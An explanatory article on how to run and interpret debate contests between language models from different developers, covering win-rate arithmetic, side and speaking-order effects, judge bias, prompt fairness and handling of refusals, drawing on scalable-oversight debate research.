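# Comparing frontier language models as debaters: how to run the contests and what the win rates mean

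## What a debate between two models measures

In a debate between language models, two models argue for opposing answers to the same question, and a judge, either a person or a third model, reads the exchange and names a winner. When the debaters come from different developers, such as OpenAI and Google, the share of verdicts each wins is partly a comparison of the two products. But a verdict also depends on which answer each model had to defend, which model spoke last and what the judge likes. Anyone who runs or reads about such a contest has to separate these influences from differences between the models.

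### How a debate runs

The experimenter starts with a question and two opposed answers. Each model receives a prompt with the rules, a length limit and the answer it must defend. The models write speeches for a fixed number of rounds, then a judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds with at most 150 words per speech and gave each debater a scratchpad that the other participants could not see.

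*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a typical exchange, about why the family in a science-fiction story is travelling together. One debater had to argue that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and the other that they hope to make money. One quoted a passage about building a community and having many children, the other quoted a grandfather's remark about a hundred million dollars, and each then accused the other of misreading the passage it had quoted. The judge, which had never seen the story, had to choose an answer based on four short speeches and give its confidence in that choice, between 50% and 100%.

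In a sequential debate, the models take turns, so the second speaker can read the first speaker's latest speech and attack it. In a simultaneous debate, both models write each round without seeing the other's speech for that round. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran both formats on the same questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*.

Why the family is travelling is an answer-key question, meaning the experimenter knows the correct answer, so one debater defends a true answer and the other a false one. Other contests use motions, which are contested claims with no agreed true answer, and one debater supports the motion while the other opposes it. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) used topics such as whether alternative energy can effectively replace fossil fuels. Nobody can mark a judge's verdict on a motion right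 or wrong, so it records only which case the judge found better.

### From supervision to competition

The set-up originated in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which asked how people could train systems to give good answers to questions that people cannot check themselves, and proposed having a second system look for flaws. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides who won, and each agent tries only to win. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know about passports beforehand, because each agent has a reason to bring up whatever damages the other's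 case.

All of this assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues could test that assumption only on a toy problem at the time, in which two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed and revealed the image to the judge one pixel at a time. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the dishonest one had to commit to its false digit in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images.

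Irving and colleagues wanted debaters of equal strength, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute, so they used the same model for both sides. This arrangement is known as self-play debate. Much of the later work kept it and measured judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Khan and colleagues reported 76% accuracy for model judges that read debates about a hidden text, against 48% for judges given only the question and the two answers. Other results are mixed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Debate beat consultancy on all nine of their tasks, but where the debaters had no hidden text to draw on, it gave a weaker judge little or no advantage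 over answering alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also concludes from the experiments so far that debate beats consultancy, provided the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. Two papers from October 2026 are more critical of debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) attributes its weakness to how judges reason, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate moved the accuracy of some model judges towards chance.

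That dispute is about whether judges find the truth, whereas contests between developers' models are run to find out which model wins and why. A model that debates a copy of itself wins exactly half the time when results are averaged over both sides, so its win rate is uninformative. When two different models debate, the contest measures the imbalance between them, which Irving and colleagues hoped to avoid.

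The supervision researchers also needed such contests to rank debaters. Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters built from four models, then checked whether judges were more accurate when the more persuasive debaters argued against copies of themselves. Moniri and colleagues, whose goal was the ranking itself, set nine models against one another on 25 topics, with GPT-4 as judge. Their ranking was close to that of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between chatbots' answers. Carro and colleagues compared four models from three developers; OpenAI's o3 won 76% of its sequential debates against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both sets of models are now well out of date, but the methods are still useful.

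### The win rate

Khan and colleagues define the win rate as the share of questions on which the judge picks a given debater's answer. For debater A, over N questions:

$$W_A = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_N}{N}$$

Here $W_A$ is A's win rate, and $w_i$ equals 1 if the judge picks A's answer on question $i$ and 0 if it picks B's. If A wins 130 debates out of 200, its win rate is 0.65. The formula needs no answer key and works equally well for motions.

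A model's win rate depends on which answers it had to defend, because some are easier to argue for. Khan and colleagues therefore ran each match again with the answers exchanged and averaged the results. A side-swapped pair is two debates on one question between the same models, with the sides exchanged. The balanced win rate is the average over both sides and, where possible, both orders.

"Side" here means only the answer or stance that a debater defends. Speaking order is who speaks first and who speaks last, and presentation order is whose text or label the judge sees first. In a simultaneous debate nobody has the last word, but one speech still has to appear above the other in the transcript, so Khan and colleagues had their judge models read every debate twice, with the debaters' order reversed the second time. This wouldn't work for a sequential debate, because replies would appear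 above the speeches they answer. Both kinds of order can matter. Carro and colleagues found a bias towards the second speaker in sequential debates, and the open-source judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* leaned towards the argument presented first in simultaneous ones.

### What goes into a verdict

A simple equation keeps these influences apart. It treats each verdict as the result of several pushes, some towards A and some towards B, that add up:

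$$\ln\frac{P(A\ \text{wins})}{P(B\ \text{wins})} = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + s + o + j$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds that A wins, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. Zero means an even contest, +1 means A has a 73% chance of winning, and +2 means an 88% chance. Negative values favour B by the same amounts. Log-odds of $x$ correspond to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-x})$ that A wins.

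On the right, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two models' skills at winning debates. The side term $s$ is the advantage of A's side on this particular question, $o$ is the effect of speaking order, and $j$ is the judge's leaning towards A over B for reasons other than argument quality. With the skill terms alone, the equation is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rate players from their match results. The Elo ratings in the debate papers use the same model on a different scale, where one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. The remaining terms act like handicaps. Irving and colleagues suggested treating speaking order this way, as in the board game Go, where the second player receives 6.5 extra points to make up for moving second.

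Suppose A and B are equally skilled, but A has the easier side (+1.0) and the last word (+0.5). The log-odds of A winning are then 1.5, so A wins about 82% of such debates. The table adds some variations. All the values are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Case | Skill gap | Side | Order | Judge's leaning | Log-odds | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill, A has the easier side and the last word | 0 | +1.0 | +0.5 | 0 | +1.5 | 82% |
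| The same models, side and order exchanged | 0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 18% |
| A weaker, with the easier side and the last word | −1.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 62% |
| Equal skill, judge leans to A, easier side and last word | 0 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 | 87% |
| The same, side and order exchanged | 0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.4 | −1.1 | 25% |

In the simultaneous debates run by Carro and colleagues, an average of 84.5% of the 24 verdicts on each question favored the same stance, across all the pairings of debaters and with each model arguing both stances. If every question were equally lopsided, the side term, meaning the advantage of arguing the favored stance, would be about 1.7 in log-odds, perhaps a little less because some agreement arises by chance. The ratings of o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in the same debates differ by 98 Elo points, or less than 0.6 in log-odds. On those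 questions, the stance a model was assigned probably mattered more than which of these two models it was.

Exchanging sides and speaking order reverses the signs of $s$ and $o$, so A's wins average 50% across the first two rows of the table, as they should for equal models. The judge's leaning, $j$, keeps its sign, so A averages 56% over the last two rows. A symmetric design therefore cancels the effects of side and speaking order but not the judge's leaning, although Moniri and colleagues hold that the symmetry of theirs makes the contest fair whatever the judge. In their main experiment GPT-4 was both the judge and a debater, and it beat Llama-2-13b on 24 topics to none. With Llama-3-70b as judge the score was 21 to none, so most of that margin was presumably real. Checking this required a second judge, because results from one judge show only the sum of the skill gap and the leaning. Changing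 the judge can even reorder the systems, as the preregistered study *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports.

Skill in the equation also has a narrower meaning than usual, the ability to persuade this judge on this kind of question. Moniri and colleagues acknowledge that a weak judge may favor the model that sounds more factual over the one that is more factual.

The equation also simplifies by giving each side a fixed value, when a side can be worth more to one model than to another. Carro and colleagues found models more persuasive when they defended a stance they had favoured before the debate. In the tournament that Khan and colleagues ran, debaters that were more persuasive overall gained a larger advantage from defending the correct answer. The equation is still useful because anyone who reports a win rate with it has to say what happened to each term.

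### Three senses of "model identity"

If A still beats B after all the exchanges, the difference between the models could lie in their real abilities and habits, their recognisable styles, or the names that the judge sees.

Most people want to compare the models' abilities and habits, which belong to the skill terms. These include a model's knowledge, how quickly it finds the flaw in an opposing argument, and whether it concedes points under pressure.

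A model's style consists of the traits that would let a reader guess who wrote a text with the name removed, such as a fondness for headings, certain stock phrases or a particular way of opening a rebuttal. Models from one developer, called a model family, tend to share these traits because they share training data. A judge from the same family as a debater may favour that style more than the text deserves, which is called self-preference. This could have happened in the contest that Carro and colleagues ran, where Claude 3.5 Haiku judged debates that included Claude Sonnet 4. Any such favour is part of $j$.

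The debater's name is the easiest of these to control. The judge's prompt in that study has a slot for each debater's name, which an experimenter can fill with "Debater A" or the name of a famous product. If the verdict changes when only the name changes, the difference isn't due to how well either model argued.

The line between ability and style is less clear. When Moniri and colleagues asked their judge for the main reason behind each verdict, it often credited GPT-4 with coherence and Vicuna-7b, a much smaller model, with concision. Concision might make a debater better, or this judge might simply prefer it. Khan and colleagues found that model judges preferred longer speeches, so they set strict word limits. Nobody has a clean rule for separating ability from style in such cases. In practice, experimenters can change a debater's name without changing the text, or change the wording without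 changing the argument. An advantage that survives both changes is more likely to come from ability, though the judge may still favor that kind of argument.

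## Choosing the questions, the debate format and the model settings

How well a model debates depends on its settings. The same model can answer immediately or reason for minutes before answering, with or without web search. An experimenter first has to decide whether to compare two products as their developers ship them, two models at equal cost, or two models at their best. This choice determines most of the settings and may change which model wins.

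### What to compare

To compare products as shipped, the experimenter leaves every setting at the developer's default, as Carro and colleagues did. The results are useful to customers who won't change the settings. The experimenter still has to say which product was tested, because developers often ship one model in two forms. In a chat app, the model usually comes with web search and the developer's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads first. Programmers who call the model directly usually get neither.

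Default settings can hide large differences in computation. In *DS@GT at Touché*, Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar (2025) describe entering six models from three developers in Touché, a competition in which systems debate a simulated opponent using arguments retrieved from a database. All six had the same limit of 60 words per reply. Judging by the team's usage records, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 1,400 output tokens per reply, against about 60 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. (Tokens are the word fragments developers use to measure and price text.) Most of Gemini's tokens were hidden reasoning, which is billed as output.

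Someone with a fixed budget would rather compare models at equal cost. In the same records, a reply from Claude Opus 4 cost about 2.7 cents, roughly 120 times as much as one from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cost about 0.02 cents. The experimenter can run some trial debates to find the average cost per debate, then raise the cheaper model's reasoning effort or let it write several drafts until the costs match. A gap this large may be impossible to close, in which case the experimenter should report the cost next to the win rate. Equal token counts don't give equal costs, because developers charge different prices and divide text into tokens differently.

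Comparing models at their best means trying to get the strongest speeches out of each. Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N versions of a speech and another model picks the most persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo both scored these drafts and judged the tournament, so the procedure favoured speeches that suited that judge. Even so, the choice of underlying model predicted persuasiveness better than such enhancements did. Prompts can always be improved further, and an experimenter who spends a week on one model's prompt and an hour on the other's is partly measuring their own effort. Both models therefore need the same amount of tuning.

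| Setting | Products as shipped | Models at equal cost | Models at their best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Default | Adjusted until average bills match | Highest available |
| Token budget | Default | Same limit in money | High enough to avoid cutting off replies |
| Temperature | Default | Default | Tuned for each model in trial debates |
| System prompt | The product's own, if any | Same short prompt | Tuned for each model with equal effort |
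| Tools | Those in the product | Same tools, with their cost included | Every useful tool the judge can check |
| Version | The one customers get that day | Dated snapshot | Dated snapshot of the strongest version |

Temperature controls how much a model's wording varies between runs. Some models don't accept this setting, and the same temperature can produce different amounts of variation in two models, so matching it doesn't guarantee that they debate under the same conditions.

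The exact model version matters in all three comparisons, and a model's name may not identify it. Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, explain that some of the names they used included a date and fixed a snapshot, while others pointed to whatever version the developer was serving. Their model list gives 7 May 2025 as the release date of their Gemini 2.5 Pro preview, but the usage records for 24 June show a version dated 5 June. Anyone repeating the experiment from the list alone could test the wrong version. Experimenters should save the version that the developer's system reports with each reply.

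### Motions, answer keys and hidden texts

Motions suit a contest about persuasion because they have no correct answer for the judge to remember. The judge's opinions can still decide the result, and Carro and colleagues attribute much of the agreement between verdicts in their contest to what the judge already believed. They started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which rewording the question did not change any of the four models' stances. The ranking might differ on questions where the models' stances are less stable.

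If the questions have known answers, the experimenter can calculate separate win rates for defending true and false answers, and see whether the winner misled the judge. These questions are less useful if the judge already knows the answers. The dataset in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers scientific and technical subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Yet GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the correct claim about 85% of the time before reading a debate. With such a judge, the debater defending the true answer has a large advantage, whichever model it is. The experimenter can avoid this by first asking the judge the questions without a debate and keeping only those on which it does little better than chance.

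The wrong answer must be chosen as carefully as the right one. Khan and colleagues chose the most tempting wrong option for each question, whereas Kenton and colleagues picked one at random, which sometimes leaves a debater with an answer that nobody could defend. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) let the debater propose its own. They took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a public exam-style test, gave one model the official answer to defend, and told the other model that this answer was wrong and to propose a better one. The debate then also tests a model's skill at finding a defensible alternative. But the two debates in a side-swapped pair may involve different wrong answers, so swapping sides no longer cancels the side term exactly.

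Questions from public tests may have been in a model's training data. To test the effect, Cao and Zhao trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the 50 debate questions. Its accuracy on them rose from 50% to 82%, but it won only 46% of its debates against the untrained version. They conclude that debate exposes memorisation. The design implies about 100 debates, too few to distinguish 46% from 50%, so the result is better evidence that memorising gave no large advantage than that it did harm. It also comes from one small model, and new questions are still safer.

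The judge can't have memorised an answer that depends on a text it has never seen. Khan and colleagues gave debaters, but not the judge, science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. A tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the story, and the judge was told to trust only those. This format tests how well a model finds evidence in a long text and presents it briefly, and it exposes invented quotations, but it reveals less about what the model knows. Kenton and colleagues object that withholding the text handicaps the judge artificially, since stronger systems will differ from their judges in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to documents. They therefore added mathematics, logic and science questions for which debaters and judge had the same information. For a comparison between developers, it is sensible to use both types of question if the experimenter reports the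 results for each separately.

A narrow set of topics can decide which model wins. Suppose, using invented numbers, that model A wins 65% of debates about law and 40% of debates about everything else. If 80% of the questions are about law, A wins 60% overall. If the two groups have equal weight, it wins 52.5%. Having the models swap sides doesn't correct this, because A's knowledge of law helps it on both sides. Narrow sets also favour models that are willing to argue about the chosen subject. The experimenter should choose the topics and their weights before seeing any results, and publish win rates for each group. Cao and Zhao used 50 questions, which are enough to support an overall ranking but, they say, too few for reliable conclusions about individual subjects.

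### Rounds, turns and sides

To put the difference between simultaneous and sequential debates exactly, let $T_{r-1}$ be the transcript of all speeches before round $r$, and let $a_r$ and $b_r$ be the speeches of debaters A and B in that round. In a simultaneous debate, both depend on the same transcript:

$$a_r = A(T_{r-1}), \qquad b_r = B(T_{r-1})$$

In a sequential debate where A speaks first, B also reads A's new speech:

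$$a_r = A(T_{r-1}), \qquad b_r = B(T_{r-1}, a_r)$$

Over three rounds of simultaneous debate, each model can answer two of its opponent's speeches. In the sequential version, where A speaks first, B can answer all three of A's speeches, but A can still answer only two of B's. Model judges have leaned towards the second speaker, but human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* leaned towards the first.

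The choice between sequential and simultaneous debates can also affect which model ranks higher. In the sequential debates that Carro and colleagues ran, Gemini 2.0 Flash finished 6 Elo points above GPT-4o, which is practically a tie. In their simultaneous debates, GPT-4o finished 53 points ahead, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 58%. GPT-4o may be worse at debating in turns, but some of the change in ranking could also come from how the sides were assigned. In every simultaneous match-up, both models defended both stances. In the sequential match-ups, the models debated twice and took turns choosing a stance, with the opponent taking the other. If they preferred opposite stances, each model defended its preferred stance both times.

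Other evidence also suggests that models react differently to taking turns. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models discussed moral dilemmas and could change their verdicts. The GPT model tended to keep its verdict when all the models answered at once, but moved towards the others when they answered one after another. Those models were free to agree, so the effect may be weaker when each model has a side to defend.

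Many formats combine the two types. The models can write their openings blind, without seeing each other's, and then take turns. A blind opening shows how a model builds a case on its own, whereas a second speaker who has read the first opening can simply attack it. Cross-questions, which the opponent must answer directly, make it harder to ignore a weak point. A closing speech tests whether a model can identify the issue that matters most, and a ban on new evidence in closings prevents claims that nobody has time to check. Each of these parts favours a different skill, so a model that is good at questioning will do better in a format with more questions.

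Three rounds is a common choice. Kenton and colleagues found that the number of turns had little effect on judge accuracy, though that doesn't rule out an effect on which model wins. Cao and Zhao required two rounds and let the judge ask for up to three more. Their 5,500 debates contain just over 11,000 rounds, so most must have ended after two. A fixed number of rounds is simpler and gives every pair of models the same opportunity to reply.

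The experimenter should normally assign the sides, because swapping them balances the win rate. A contest in which the models choose their own sides measures something different. When Carro and colleagues told models about a judge whose opinions conflicted with theirs, the models often chose the stance the judge would like. In the "open debate" of Kenton and colleagues, one debater defends the answer it would have given if asked directly. If models from different developers debated this way, the more knowledgeable model would defend the correct answer more often, and the win rate would combine knowledge with debating skill. This may be acceptable when comparing products, provided the report doesn't present the result as debating skill alone.

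### One prompt for two developers' models

Giving both models the same prompt can be unfair because they may respond to it differently. Carro and colleagues used a prompt that calls for persuasive rhetoric, makes winning the primary objective and forbids conceding. One model may follow this literally, while another may soften its claims because its developer trained it to present both sides. Refining the prompt by testing it on only one of the models makes the contest less fair.

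Results from a single prompt are hard to interpret, as the DS@GT entry shows. All six models received a prompt describing a respectful "debate partner" meant to help a user argue better. According to Miyaguchi and Johnston, the competition's annotators found that 84% of GPT-4.1's replies met the criterion for manner (roughly, clear and orderly expression), compared with 9% of Claude Opus 4's. Opus 4 may have argued less clearly in general, or it may have done badly with this particular prompt. Testing a second prompt would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

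A better check uses at least three prompts with identical rules: one in neutral language, one that follows the first developer's published prompting advice, and one that follows the second's. Both debaters use the same prompt within a debate, and they debate every question under all three prompts, once on each side. Suppose model A wins 60% of debates under the neutral prompt, 63% under the one written for it and 46% under the one written for model B. The average is 56%, but if the differences are larger than chance would produce, the main finding is that the winner depends on the prompt. If A wins about 56% under each, the wording probably isn't responsible for its lead. Because the debates can be divided among the prompts, this check needn't require more of them than the original plan. Prompts tuned separately for each model are appropriate when the aim is to compare the models at their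 best.

### Keeping to a word limit

Word limits vary by study. Carro and colleagues allowed about 200 words per speech, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used 100 to keep human judges attentive. Since model judges often prefer longer speeches, the experimenter also needs to know how much of the allowance each model uses. Miyaguchi and colleagues measured this in trial debates on six topics, with 18 replies per model. The prompt stated the 60-word limit twice.

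| Model | Developer | Mean words | Shortest reply | Longest reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 56.5 | 25 | 63 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 54.4 | 51 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 53.0 | 46 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 51.5 | 46 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 45.1 | 32 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 44.4 | 34 | 56 |

Only the two Claude models exceeded the limit, and by at most three words. (The written account puts both maximums at 60, so the difference may come from how the team counted.) The differences in length below the limit matter more. Opus 4 averaged 27% more words than Gemini 2.5 Flash and varied most in the length of its replies. The OpenAI models were the most consistent. These are old models and a small sample, but they show that a shared limit doesn't produce speeches of equal length.

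Models that wrote longer replies in the trial didn't necessarily score higher in the competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro's trial replies were shorter than Claude Sonnet 4's, but the annotators gave it an average score of 0.65, well above Claude Sonnet 4's 0.38. However, the annotators scored single replies against four criteria and didn't choose the winner of a debate.

A program should count the words as soon as a model finishes a speech. If the speech is too long, the model can have one chance to shorten it, with the same rule for both debaters. Cutting the text off at the limit would penalise a model that puts its strongest point last. The published results should include each model's average speech length, so that readers can see whether the winner also wrote more.

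### Refusals, concessions and missing speeches

Some debates will fail because a model refuses to defend its side, a developer's safety filter blocks the prompt or the reply (a content block), or the reply comes back blank. Blank replies often occur because the model used its whole token budget on hidden reasoning. A limit of 500 output tokens may be too low even for a 60-word reply, since Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged nearly three times that many in the DS@GT records.

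The experimenter needs rules for failed replies before the contest starts. A connection error has nothing to do with the model, so the experimenter can rerun the debate. If replies are blank because the token limit was too low, the experimenter should raise it for both models and repeat the affected debates, unless the limit is part of an equal-cost comparison. A model that refuses once may comply on the next attempt, but repeating the request until it does hides its tendency to refuse. If the plan allows retries after refusals, both models should get the same number, and the report should state how often each refused the first time.

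Concessions are harder to detect because the model keeps writing. Miyaguchi and Johnston give an example in which the simulated opponent argued that the Earth is round. GPT-4.1 should have challenged this, but it remarked on the limits of photographs and then offered more evidence for a round Earth. The annotators failed the reply on all four criteria, while six model judges passed it on all four. A model judge may therefore miss that a debater has changed sides, so someone should read a sample of the transcripts to check.

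Some experimenters try to prevent concessions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required each argument to stay consistent with a broader true or false position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise make the same claim in different words. Banning concessions doesn't always work. *Arguing for the Truth* reports that debaters sometimes put scientific accuracy or ethics first. When a debater does concede, its speech should stay in the transcript and the judge should decide the debate as usual. The experimenter should count concessions separately, since admitting that a false answer is false lowers a model's win rate but may be a sign of honesty.

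The rules should count an unreadable verdict as missing, and a judge that produces many of them isn't suitable. In Cao and Zhao's contest, the defender of the official answer won by default if the judge hadn't decided after five rounds. One weak judge, Mistral 7B, kept giving verdicts in the wrong format, and the software counted these as wins for the defender too. The four debaters in that test each defended in half of their 300 debates, and they finished with 150, 151, 150 and 149 wins. Anyone who saw only these totals might conclude that the models were equally good.

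The treatment of refusals can change the main result. Suppose two models have 100 debates scheduled. Model A refuses to argue in 10 and wins 54 of the 90 that finish:

$$\frac{54}{90} = 60\% \qquad\qquad \frac{54}{100} = 54\%$$

The first figure measures how often A wins when it agrees to debate. The second counts refusals as losses and is closer to the experience of a customer who needs an argument for an assigned side. Publishing both lets readers choose the one that fits their purpose. The report should also list the number of refusals, content blocks and blank replies for each model, by question and side.

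Refusals also disturb the balance between sides. Suppose A was assigned the easier side in 50 debates and the harder side in the other 50, and all 10 of its refusals were on the harder side. If it won 36 of 50 on the easier side and 18 of 40 on the harder one, its win rates are 72% and 45%, which average 58.5%. Pooling all finished debates gives a slightly higher figure, 60%, because the easier side gets more weight. Even 58.5% may be too high if the questions A refused were the hardest to argue. The experimenter can also drop the side-swapped counterpart of each refused debate, which leaves 40 complete pairs, but those pairs cover only the questions that A argued from both sides.

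## Balancing sides and speaking order

Even when no model refuses, a win rate can mislead if one model had the easier side or the last word more often. Swapping sides and speaking order corrects this, but the ways of doing so differ in cost and in how much the experimenter learns.

### The four versions of a debate

Two models, A and B, take turns debating a motion, one arguing PRO and the other CON. A can argue either side and speak either first or last, so the debate has four versions. In the table, $d$ is the skill gap between A and B, $s$ is the advantage of arguing PRO, and $o$ is the advantage of speaking last, all in log-odds. The last column uses invented values in which A is slightly better ($d = 0.4$), PRO is the easier side ($s = 1.0$), and speaking last helps a little ($o = 0.5$).

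| A argues | Opens | Has the last word | Log-odds that A wins | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO | A | B | $d + s - o$ | 71% |
| PRO | B | A | $d + s + o$ | 87% |
| CON | A | B | $d - s - o$ | 25% |
| CON | B | A | $d - s + o$ | 48% |

A wins 58% on average. The experimenter can also measure the side effect by comparing A's results as PRO with its results as CON, and the order effect by comparing its results as opener and closer. For answer-key questions, the true and false answers replace PRO and CON. It's best to run all four versions of a question close together and in random order, since a developer may update a model during the contest.

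Four debates per question are expensive, so many experimenters leave some versions out. The next table applies several plans to the same invented example.

| Plan | Debates for 100 questions | A wins | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four versions | 400 | 58% | Cost |
| Models exchange sides, PRO always opens | 200 | 59% | Side and order effects are inseparable |
| Models exchange sides, A always opens | 200 | 48% | B always has the last word |
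| Models exchange order, A always argues PRO | 200 | 79% | A always has the easier side |
| Models exchange sides, PRO opens on half the questions and CON on the rest | 200 | 58% | Side and order effects are separable only on average |

If the models swap sides but A always speaks first, A looks weaker even though it is the better model. The last plan is usually best because it is fair to both models and takes half as many debates as running every version.

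Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, ran all four versions of every match. Their contestants were different debating prompts for the same model, but the schedule would work equally well for models from different developers. *Arguing for the Truth* ran two versions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapping roles.

Simultaneous debates take less work to balance. The judge can read each debate in a side-swapped pair twice, with a different model's text first each time. This gives four verdicts from two debates, and each second reading requires only one more call to the judge.

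The wording of the judge's instructions can add its own order effect. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, to judge debates between people on debate.org. When they swapped the order in which the instructions named the sides, GPT-3.5 tended to pick whichever side came second. It also preferred the label "B" to "A" and "−1" to "1". An experimenter can't rearrange the speeches in a sequential debate, but can still swap the labels and the order in which the instructions list the sides.

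### When PRO always opens

In many debating formats, PRO opens and CON closes. If the models swap sides under this rule, each opens once and closes once, so the contest is fair to both. But the experimenter can't separate the effect of the side from the effect of the speaking order. Between equally skilled models, the log-odds that PRO wins are $s - o$, where $s$ is the advantage of arguing PRO and $o$ is the advantage of speaking last. A result of 0.5 could mean that $s = 0.5$ and $o = 0$, or that $s = 2.0$ and $o = 1.5$, and more debates under the same rule would not show which is correct.

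The two effects can also hide each other. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured the side that spoke last. After they shuffled the labels and their positions, it still leaned towards PRO. If PRO always spoke first and CON last, the two biases would partly cancel with such a judge. PRO and CON might then win about equally often, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that neither side nor order mattered.

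Moniri and colleagues used this kind of design. Each pair of models debated each of the 25 topics twice, switching sides for the second debate. The side set both the stance and the speaking order. The model on Side 1 opened and argued one stance, apparently the "yes" answer, and the model on Side 2 closed.

They also set each model against a copy of itself as a control. Both sides are then equally skilled, so any consistent pattern in the verdicts must come from the topic, the speaking order or the judge. When Llama-2-7b debated itself, the same side won both runs on 24 of the 25 topics, Side 1 on 14 and Side 2 on 10. The exception was whether a college education is worth it. If the judge had picked winners at random, the same side would have won both runs on about 12 or 13 topics.

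Speaking order alone can't explain this pattern. Side 1 opened on every topic, so a judge influenced only by order would have favoured the same side throughout. The stance must have mattered on many topics. On whether Santa Claus exists, for example, Side 2 won both runs by eight points to six. Speaking last may still have decided some closer topics, but the design makes it impossible to tell which.

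The other models' self-play debates show a similar pattern. Across all nine models, neither copy came out ahead on about nine topics in ten. Even two different models often tied. When Llama-2-7b met the larger Llama-2-13b, 19 of the 25 topics ended level, with each model winning one debate. The larger model took the other six, so the published score is 6–0. It has a smaller lead when individual debates are counted, with 30 wins, 19 losses and one draw, or a balanced win rate of 61% if the draw counts as half a win.

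Before the main contest, an experimenter can run a trial in which a model debates itself. If the same side of a question wins nearly every time, two models of similar skill will probably win one debate each when they swap sides, and the experimenter will learn little about which is better. Replacing some of these questions with more even ones makes better use of the budget, provided the experimenter does so before the models under comparison meet. Using more than one model in the trial is also sensible, because one model may be able to defend a side that another can't.

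### Evidence on the last word

Carro and colleagues ran the largest test of speaking order in contests between developers' models. Each of their four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated every other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. Each of the six pairs debated all 145 questions twice with sequential speeches and twice with simultaneous ones, for a total of 1,740 debates in each format. Each model made three speeches per debate in both formats.

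The judge read each simultaneous debate twice, with the order of the speeches reversed the second time. This doesn't work for sequential debates, so Carro and colleagues used a "pseudo-swap", in which they ran a new debate on the same question with the other model opening. For their ratings, a model scored 1 on a question if it won both debates, 0.5 if it won one and 0 if it lost both. A pseudo-swap lets each model speak last once, but it is a weaker test of the judge than a second reading. If a judge changes its verdict after reading the same speeches in a different order, the cause must be either the order or random variation in the judge's answers. In a pseudo-swap the speeches change too, so the second speaker may win because judges give more weight to what they read last, or because it had one more speech to answer and argued better as a result.

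In five of the six pairs of models, the second speaker won far more debates than chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each pair met in 290 sequential debates. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker should have won between about 128 and 162 of them, allowing for chance variation.

Some of this advantage may have come from the stances. The opener chose its stance, often against its own opinions, to suit the judge described in its prompt. But the prompt for the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, omitted this description and included an instruction to be objective. If Haiku's views resembled the debaters', openers often chose the stance it found less convincing. Swapping which model opens doesn't fix this, because the new opener also chooses its stance. Stance seems to have mattered a great deal. On an average question, 85.9% of the sequential verdicts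 favoured the same stance, even though the models took turns to speak last. To measure the effect of the last word alone, the experimenter would have to assign the stances and run all four versions.

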